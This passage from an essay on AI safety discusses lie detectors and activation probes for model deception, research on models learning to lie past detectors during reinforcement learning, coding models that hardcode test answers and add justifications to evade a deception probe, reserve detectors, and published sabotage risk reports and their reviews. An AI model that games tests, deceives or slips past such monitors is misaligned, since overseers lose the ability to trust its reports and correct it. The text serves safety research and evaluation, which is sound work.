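Withholding a model from the public also doesn't protect the company from it. An unreleased model may still write code and run experiments inside the company, as OpenAI's long-running model did. So with Astra, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use, and began monitoring all sessions in full, including the written reasoning.

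No developer appears to have publicly reported pausing or shelving a model because of a reading of its activations. Developers do use such readings for smaller decisions. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation-reading classifiers to its defences against cyber misuse, and Google and Anthropic have also used probes to screen requests. But these systems look for misuse by people, and each alarm affects one request or conversation. So there is good precedent for limited responses, but withdrawing a model because of a lie detector's result remains untested.

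### Training a model on the detector's output

A developer with a good lie detector could use it in training by penalising every answer it flags. This requires no knowledge of the mechanism and no direct edit to the weights, but the model may learn to evade the detector and keep lying.

In 2025, Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave tested this on Llama models with up to 8 billion weights. They sent answers that a lie detector had flagged to careful labellers who could recognise a lie, and the rest to labellers who could be fooled and tended to prefer the lie. Lying therefore paid off only if it got past the detector. The result depended on three things:

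- How much the model explored. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes new answers and learns from their scores, some models ended up lying more than 85% of the time while evading the detector. With DPO, which learns from a fixed set of paired answers, lying stayed below 25% at realistic levels of recall.
- The detector's recall. GRPO produced honest models when the detector caught a large enough share of lies.
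- How strongly training penalised the model for moving away from its original predictions, as measured by KL divergence. A strong enough penalty also led to honesty with GRPO.

The effect of exploration makes sense because a model that writes thousands of new answers will eventually produce a lie that the detector misses, and training will reward that lie. A model trained on a fixed dataset has far fewer chances to find one.

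In 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues, including Cundy and Gleave, studied how models evade detection in a more natural setting. The models solved coding problems and could cheat by hardcoding test answers. Some stayed honest. Others cheated, but their activations no longer triggered the deception probe. A third group cheated and wrote answers that got past the probe, usually by including a justification for the cheat.

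The changes in activations happened with or without a penalty from the probe, so they came from ordinary drift during reinforcement learning. The penalty encouraged only the justifications. The way reinforcement learning usually works explains this. For each answer the model writes, the update to its weights is roughly

change ∝ (R − λD) × ∇ log π(answer)

R is the reward for the task, D is the detector's score, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The last factor is the change in weights that would make that answer more likely. Training therefore favours answers that happen to score low, but it does not calculate how to change the activations behind a given answer to lower D. Sending the training signal back through the probe would add that calculation, which is a good reason not to do it.

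Models that learn to justify themselves can still get past a deception probe, as Haralambiev's "Fanatic" also did. But training on a detector doesn't always lead to evasion. The models that Taufeeque and colleagues trained became honest when both the detector penalty and the KL penalty were high enough.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes to find claims that Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 12-billion-parameter model, seemed to be making up, and rewarded the model for correcting or withdrawing them. The trained model hallucinated 58% less than the original when the probes also ran alongside it in use, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same. Goodfire ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model to compute the rewards, so the model in training couldn't increase its reward just by changing its own activations. It could still have learned wording that produced wrong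 probe readings on the frozen copy.

Hallucination is a favourable case because people can check the model's claims against outside sources. If the model had learned to evade the probes while still making things up, Goodfire could have found out. A company that trains away signs of a hidden goal usually has no comparable way to check whether the goal is gone.

### Keeping a detector in reserve

A detector used in training becomes less useful as a check even if the training mostly works. Suppose a detector raises no alarm for 99% of honest answers and 20% of lies. The absence of an alarm is then useful evidence, because it is about five times as likely for an honest answer as for a lie. If training leaves mainly the lies that the detector misses, so that it now raises no alarm for 95% of them, the absence of an alarm is about equally likely for honest answers and lies, and the developer learns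 almost nothing from it. The model may well be more honest than before, but the developer can no longer use this detector to show that.

One precaution is to keep a second detector out of training. How much this helps depends on how many of the same lies the two detectors miss. For example, two detectors might each catch 80 out of 100 lies of different kinds, including 70 that both catch. Training against the first detector removes the 80 lies it catches. The second catches only 10 of the remaining 20, so its recall falls from 80% to 50% even though nobody trained against it. If both detectors caught the same 80 lies, the second would catch none of the remaining 20. A reserve detector should therefore differ from the first in both its training data and its inputs. A second probe fitted to the same examples may add very little.

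An alarm from a reserve detector is evidence that training has left deception that the first detector misses. The company can use this evidence once without much trouble, by discarding the run or withholding the model. If it keeps adjusting the training until the reserve detector also stops raising alarms, it has in effect trained on both detectors, which is the problem Amodei warned about with repeated scans.

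A reserve detector can't make up for failures that affect lie detectors in general, such as missing a model that believes its harmful behaviour is justified. It can also go out of date through the same drift that Taufeeque and colleagues observed in training without a detector penalty, so the company has to keep testing it on known lies. But if the company used those results to choose between training runs, it would also select for models that the detector misses.

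### What current safety arguments rest on

Companies' published risk assessments show how much they rely on detection in practice. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 puts the risk of catastrophic sabotage at very low but not negligible. It makes four main claims:

1. Anthropic's usual training is relatively unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, consistent goals of its own.
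2. An assessment that included simulated scenarios, monitoring and interpretability found no evidence of such goals.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down, and to carry out complex long-term plans, would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

Anthropic didn't consider any of the first three claims sufficient by itself, but the four claims aren't independent. A clean assessment means little if the model could have hidden its goals, so the second claim depends on the third. The third and fourth both depend on what the model can't do, so a more capable model would weaken the second, third and fourth claims together.

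The evaluation group METR has reviewed several of these arguments. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR based some of its confidence on the limited capabilities of Claude Opus 4. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting claims weak. It also gave weight to the weeks people had spent using the model without a major incident. That kind of evidence isn't available when a company is deciding whether to release a model.

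Anthropic's later *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers more capable models, rates catastrophic harm as likely to be mitigated if the misalignment is known, or if it is unknown but limited to certain contexts. It rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" if unknown misalignment affects the model's behaviour everywhere. The safeguards are therefore weakest against pervasive misalignment that detection has missed.

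Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of that argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the safeguards or the alignment training. They thought the report fell well short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal if the risk were higher. Details withheld from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence implied.

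This review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but METR says nothing was redacted and the conclusions didn't change. The criticism is of Anthropic's methods as a whole, not of probes or reading activations in particular.

Limited capability may not provide this reassurance for much longer. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. A model can be good at research without being good at hiding its intentions, so crossing that threshold wouldn't show that the July models could have fooled their assessors. But a company that uses such models to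 do its research gives them more opportunities to sabotage that research.
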